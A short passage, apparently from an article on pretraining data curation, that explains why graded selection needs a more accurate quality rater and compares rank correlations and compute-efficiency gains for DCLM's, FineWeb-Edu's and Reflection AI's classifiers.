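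Graded use also requires a more accurate rater. With a single cut-off, the rater only has to place pages correctly above or below it, but with a curve it has to rank mediocre pages correctly against good ones, and good ones against excellent ones. When Reflection AI compared rankings of about 100 documents with those of a stronger judge model, DCLM's classifier had a rank correlation of 0.02, FineWeb-Edu's rater 0.37 and the company's own classifier 0.88. The company's classifier had an advantage because it learned from a similar judge. In training runs with the same repetition curve, data chosen with the company's classifier gave 1.35 times the compute efficiency of data chosen with DCLM's, a larger gain than the 10% from the curve itself.
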